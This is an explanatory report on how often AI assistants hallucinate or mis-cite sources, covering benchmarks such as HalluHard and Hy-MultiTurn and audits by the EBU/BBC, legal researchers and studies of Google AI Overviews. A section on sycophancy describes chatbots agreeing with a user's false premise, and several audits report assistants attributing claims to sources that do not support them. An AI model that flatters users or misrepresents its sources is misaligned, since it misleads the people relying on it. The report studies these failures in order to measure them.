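Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took about ten hours. This is how often each automatic judge matched the labels they agreed on:

| Comparison | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
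| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge was the best of the three on content, though the sample was small and came from one field. Results were similar in a separate check of 100 legal claims, where a human annotator accepted 94% of the judge's decisions on references and 86% of those on content.

Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one real article because the citation gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. In another case, it accepted a legal rule that the cited judgment only loosely implied. Because the judge errs in both directions, it can show large differences between models but not small ones. It also ignores claims without a citation, so a model's weakest claims could go undetected if they are left uncited.

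### What web search fixed

Fan and colleagues tested 100 conversations in each of the three citation fields and all 200 in programming. Two models also ran with web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
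| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search roughly halved the average for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But nearly all of Claude's gain came from research and medicine, and search did not improve GPT-5.2's results on legal cases. The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine shares of replies, for programming, with shares of claims, for everything else.

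On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Among claims whose reference was real, about a quarter of Claude's and about half of GPT-5.2's were unsupported.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open the papers they found because many were PDFs. A model that has only a title and summary can cite the right paper and still guess at its details. Claude's rate may be lower because it cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to open. If so, the difference depends as much on which sources the models chose as on how carefully they read them.

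Reasoning for longer had mixed effects. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, but higher at the medium setting than at the low. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more works when they reasoned more, which gave them more opportunities for error.

These error rates don't represent ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and asked for detailed claims with citations, which makes errors more likely. The models are also about a year old. Newer and larger models did better within the benchmark (GPT-5 averaged 71.8% and GPT-5.2 58.8%, both without reasoning or search), so current models would probably have lower rates.

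### Why later turns had more errors

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because they often saw the same wrong citation more than once in a conversation. On research questions, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later:

| Model | Wrong references | Repeated later | Share |
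|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 made fewer of these errors than most of the other models but repeated more of them, so a model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better at abandoning them.

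The table is weak evidence that copying causes the rise. A model that has stored a wrong title may produce it again whether or not the title is already in the conversation. Every model repeated fewer than a quarter of its wrong references, although an early error can mislead a model even if it doesn't repeat the citation.

The follow-up questions may also have been harder. For legal cases, the model that wrote them was instructed to be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", and specific questions are more likely to need obscure sources. Error rates in the programming conversations fell in later turns, which supports this explanation. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent details. Error rates may therefore depend more on what the user asks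 next than on how long the conversation has lasted.

One could test this directly by correcting the first reply, asking the same second question again and comparing the results. Fan and colleagues did not do this.

### Newer models in longer conversations

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. Its benchmark has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, each ending in a request that depends on earlier details. The facts come from the conversation itself, so the benchmark tests how models keep track of a conversation, not whether they are faithful to documents.

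Two of its six task types are especially relevant here. In one, the user revises some values and then asks for the current ones. For example, the user sets a price of 99, raises it by 50 and later changes it back. In the other, the user refers to something from much earlier in the conversation. For example, the user gives a rule for refund tickets, later mentions a different kind of ticket, and then asks whether "it", meaning the refund ticket, still goes the same way.

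| Model | Current values | Distant references | Fully correct, all six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 78.0% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 49.9% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 76.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 67.9% | 30.4% |

The first two columns give partial credit, while the last counts only replies that met every requirement. No model was good at everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved distant references well but often reported outdated values. Ye and colleagues found that the model's own earlier replies still contained the old values, which competed with the user's corrections.

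They also left only the user's messages in the history. On tasks where values changed, the models then drifted less from the correct values. This is better evidence that a model's own replies can mislead it than repeated citations are. But on tasks that required remembering a small detail from early in the conversation, such as that the user owns a cat, the models' earlier replies helped. Deleting them all would therefore fix some errors and cause others. A developer could instead keep a separate record of the current facts and update it whenever the user corrects one.

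The scores are low partly because Ye and colleagues used difficulty as one criterion when selecting the tasks from 1,340 candidates. But the failures also occur in practice. In a sample of probably faulty conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, reviewers found 1,354 with a substantive problem, and 47.5% of these matched one of the six types.

### Agreeing with a user's false premise

When the customer asks about sending the headphones back on day 25, the chatbot should first correct the premise that the limit is 30 days. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. An automatic check can easily miss it, because "Yes, that's fine" contains no deadline to compare with the source. A checker has to expand the reply into a full sentence, as in the "according to" test, to detect the contradiction with the 14-day rule.

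Query rewriting could make the problem worse. If the rewritten question includes the phrase "30-day return period", the search may well find the general 30-day rule again, which would appear to confirm the mistake. A safer query would be "What is the return period for sale headphones?"

MTRAG-UN offers indirect evidence on how models respond when a user disputes an answer. About 15% of its questions come from users who did not understand the previous reply or disagreed with it, such as one who objects that "it was filmed in new york". Models did worse on these than on ordinary follow-up questions, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that current models are better at continuing a conversation than at correcting themselves.

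The result doesn't show how often models accept a user's false claim, because the category mixes confusion with disagreement. A user who objects may also be right, in which case the model should change its answer. A fair test would pair each question with one correct objection and one false one, so that a model could not score well by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

### Collections of labelled dialogues

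Older collections label errors in whole conversations. *HalluDial* (2024) covers conversations in which a user seeks information. It includes both errors that models made naturally and errors that they were asked to write.

DiaHalu, also from 2024, includes 210 conversations about tasks such as making bookings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote both sides, and experts labelled statements that were false, incoherent or irrelevant, or that showed "over-reliance".

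Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, tested a detector that turns a source into a database and checks replies against it. For the DiaHalu benchmark, they built the database from the conversation. This can reveal contradictions, such as a chatbot answering "30 days" in one turn and "14 days" in another to the same question. But if the chatbot wrongly answers "30 days" every time, the database will contain the same mistake and the check will miss it.

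## Citations and error rates in deployed assistants

Assistants that search the web usually link to sources so that readers can check their answers. Broadcasters, academics and fact checkers have audited those links in publicly released products. The failure rates they found range from 11% to more than half, but the audits count different things, so the rates can't be ranked against each other.

### Four ways a citation can fail

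Assistants may cite sources that do not exist. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes credible-looking links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to pages that did not exist. Some of the links were to broadcasters' own sites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation.

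An assistant may also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page contained no such description. The HalluHard results showed that web search doesn't eliminate this problem.

In other cases the source supports the claim but is outdated or unreliable. Copilot said in an answer about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire.

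Finally, a claim may have no citation. Perplexity gave the Canadian broadcaster CBC the names of five supposed children of Vladimir Putin without citing a source. Other parts of the answer had links, so a reader could easily assume that CBC had reported the names.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarize how well citations support an answer:

- Citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations
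- Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need a source

Suppose the shop's chatbot makes four statements and attaches five links:

| Statement | Links | Links that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return sale goods within 14 days | 2 | 2 |
| Return postage is free | 2 | 1 |
| Refunds take ten working days | 1 | 0 |
| Goods need their original box | 0 | 0 |

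Precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 2/4, or 0.5. If the chatbot kept only one good link, its precision would rise to 1 but its recall would fall to 0.25. Attaching every page to every statement would raise recall but lower precision. Perplexity came close to this when NRK asked it how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. It listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three in its answer.

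Invented and irrelevant sources lower precision, and missing citations lower recall. But a link to an outdated page counts as a success under both measures if the page supports the statement.

### The EBU and BBC study

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 news questions. Some also asked questions of their own. The EBU describes the sample as more than 3,000 answers, but its main percentages come from the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions. A total of 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. They called a problem "significant" if it had a material effect, such as misleading the reader.

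| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Accuracy varied much less. About 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem, and each assistant's rate was between 18% and 22%.

Without Gemini, the sourcing failure rate calculated from the EBU's counts would be 18% instead of 31%. Many of Gemini's failures were missing links, since 42% of its answers linked to no specific page. 54% of its answers credited a news organization with phrases such as "according to" but linked to someone else's page or to nothing.

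The prompt may have encouraged this behavior. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have attributed answers to those sources without actually using them. Most people presumably don't add such a request, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use.

One of the simplest questions was "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it had current information. ChatGPT supported one of its claims about Francis with a link to the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question.

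The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In those tests, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as the chatbots began to search the web. NewsGuard linked this change to a rise in false answers about the news.

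### Wrong answers and misgrounded answers

An answer can be right even though its citation is wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) graded answers and citations separately for legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They asked just over 200 questions in 2024 and assessed the answers by hand.

An answer is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it, and ungrounded if it cites nothing for its main claims. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 14 days. If its chatbot says "14 days" but links to a page about delivery charges, the answer is correct but misgrounded. If it says "30 days" and links to an outdated returns page that gives that figure, the answer is grounded but wrong.

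Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or misgrounded. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time by that definition, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The study counts ungrounded answers as incomplete, so a tool could lower its hallucination rate by omitting citations or refusing to answer.

Combining the two errors makes sense for lawyers, who need a valid authority as well as a correct rule. In one answer, LexisNexis's tool applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did set that standard, so only a grader who knew the current law would have caught the error.

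### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

A version of Gemini writes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews, more than half of which were about sports or entertainment. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

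| Result | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, at least in broad terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. In the last row, however, at least one cited page may support the claim.

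Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 that marked a claim as unsupported. But they checked each verdict against the references the model had matched to the claim, so they could have missed support that the model also overlooked.

The 11.0% includes some false alarms with other causes. The software did not read social media or video pages, although overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check, which made accurate forecasts look unsupported. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the checker found support for only 48% of claims.

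### A much higher rate for health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited the same product on 16–18 September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. HallOumi, a small detector, classified 47.1% of 12,175 statements with citations as supported.

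HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67 and rejected 30 of the other 33. Correcting its result with the formula for imperfect detectors gives

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

where 0.761 is 51/67 and 0.909 is 30/33. The corrected estimate of 56.7% is uncertain because it depends on so few human labels, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

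One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. If we count these as failures and leave out statements whose cited pages the software couldn't fully read, citation recall is about 40%. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

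For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher on medical accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer from stored knowledge and then find citations, as other models sometimes do, but their data can't show this. Their scores are also a weak test of whether unsupported statements are false, because even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content, not stated errors.

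### From claims to whole answers

A low error rate per claim can still leave most answers with an error. If each claim has probability p of being unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an answer with n claims is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 10 claims has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89^10) of containing at least one unsupported claim. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 13 claims, for which the same formula gives 78%, but 58% of the overviews actually contained at least one unsupported claim.

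Some of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones have fewer claims that could be unsupported. But the errors also cluster within particular overviews. If errors were independent, about one in 5,000 overviews with 13 claims would have more unsupported claims than supported ones. In the study, 205 of 7,491 overviews did, or about one in 37. Short overviews can't easily explain such a large gap.

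Errors are likely to cluster because all the claims in an overview depend on the same search, so one bad set of pages can affect many of them. If the model confuses two people with the same name, every detail it gives about the wrong one will be an error. Checking can also produce clusters, because when the software can't read a page, every claim that depends on it may look unsupported.

When errors cluster, fewer answers contain any, but the affected answers contain more of them. A reader who finds one unsupported claim should therefore be more suspicious of the rest of the answer.

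The 58% figure may be too low because the software did not extract every claim. In a check of 100 overviews, it missed 17% of the facts, and some of those could be unsupported.

### Why the audits give such different rates

The New York Times commissioned another test of AI Overviews from Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully back 56% of the correct answers in the latest round. That makes five rates for citation problems, each with a different meaning:

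| Audit | Answers collected | Grader | Failure counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Journalists | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Magesh and colleagues | 2024 | Researchers | Answers that are wrong or misgrounded | 17–33% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 | Claims without clear support | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | HallOumi, corrected | Cited statements without support | 43% |
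| Oumi | February 2026 | Oumi | Correct answers not fully backed by their links | 56% |

The 11% from Xu and colleagues is a share of claims, so it can't be compared directly with the EBU's 31%, which is a share of answers. Counted by answer, Xu and colleagues' rate is 58%. The threshold for a problem also matters, since the EBU's rate rises to 56% if we include sourcing problems that journalists rated as minor. The 56% and 58% are close only by coincidence, because the EBU also counted missing links.

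The two academic audits of AI Overviews found different error rates even on the same subject. About 5% of claims were unsupported in the 74 health overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, compared with 43% of cited statements in Agnoli and colleagues' study. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different grader as reasons for the gap. Difficulty probably explains only part of it, because the share of statements that HallOumi classified as supported fell only from 52% for their simplest questions to 46% for their most complex.

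The rules for support also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. They also judged each fact in a sentence separately, which can give a lower failure rate than judging whole sentences.

### Full Fact's tests

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots with falsehoods that were already circulating. It reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, including AI-generated images and stories about wars (Full Fact, 2026). The errors occurred both before and after Full Fact published articles on these falsehoods. The earlier errors might have occurred because no reliable correction existed yet. The later ones are harder to excuse, though the models may not have found the articles.

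Tests like this can reveal serious failures but not how often users encounter them, because every question is about something likely to mislead. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate Full Fact project, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID.

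Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the most sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, or applied one nation's rules to the whole of the UK. The same model could also give materially different answers on different days, so auditors who ask each question once may miss errors or catch unusual ones.

### Superseded versions

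Audits take months, and companies may update their products in the meantime. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the EBU study but on GPT-5 when the results came out. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the study's 45% figure.

The objection is sound if someone presents an old rate as current. It doesn't follow that newer versions have better citations, and the repeat measurements disagree on this:

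| Repeat measurement | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| BBC: answers with any significant problem | 51% (December 2024) | 37% (May–June 2025) |
| BBC: answers with a significant accuracy problem | 31% | 25% |
| Oumi: correct answers not fully backed by their links | 37% (October 2025) | 56% (February 2026) |

The BBC compared 362 answers with 237. The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems could be. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of questions. The EBU notes that the broadcasters had to choose them further in advance, so the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

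Between the two rounds of testing, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that Google's answers became more accurate, but their links supported them less well. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". But the same company tested both rounds, using 4,326 searches based on the same benchmark, so the change is harder to dismiss than either rate alone.

### Difficult questions

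Some audits choose questions that are likely to cause errors. Magesh and colleagues included questions with false premises, and Full Fact asked about known falsehoods. The error rates in these audits are a poor guide to how often an average search produces an error.

The EBU study is less open to this criticism. Its questions came from real searches, and the organizers chose those that most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. Even for "Where is Elon Musk from?", 14% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Xu and colleagues also used real searches, but trending ones, which over-represent sport and current events.

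HealthBench questions average 44 words, which is longer than most searches. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated their analysis on the shorter single questions, the main results held, but the share of overviews without citations fell from 9.4% to 5.8%.

### Publishers as graders

News organizations compete with AI assistants for readers, and some are in dispute with AI companies. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the EBU study, is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. The journalists in the study also had to judge whether an answer misrepresented their own employer.

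The organizers removed the assistants' names before grading, and project teams checked that each significant problem had clear evidence and the right label. Removing the names helps make comparisons between assistants fair, but it doesn't correct for any general bias against AI, because the journalists knew that every answer came from an assistant.

Some of the findings depend little on judgment, since anyone can check that Francis was not the pope or whether a link works. Ratings of context or tone leave more room for bias. Academic studies also found frequent citation failures, so competition can't be the whole explanation. But those studies used different methods, so they can't be used to measure how much competition affected the EBU's rates.

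Broadcasters have also reported good results. The US broadcaster NPR, which took part in the EBU study, later worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories.

### The missing human baseline

People also misquote sources and cite pages that don't support their claims. After the first BBC study, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often humans make similar mistakes, but the larger study did neither. The EBU acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make such errors, but argues that they have procedures for correcting them.

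A direct test would have independent graders assess a mix of journalists' and assistants' answers without knowing which were which. The closest available comparison is with ordinary search. In the NPR test, chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically, but AI summaries above the search results did worse. Huo's results may not carry over to everyday questions because they concern foreign propaganda, where a chatbot can debunk a story that a search engine only links to.

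For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages that overviews cited with the top five ordinary search results. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility, and the overviews relied more on commercial health sites. The comparison covers the quality of the sources, but not how accurately a person would have reported their contents.
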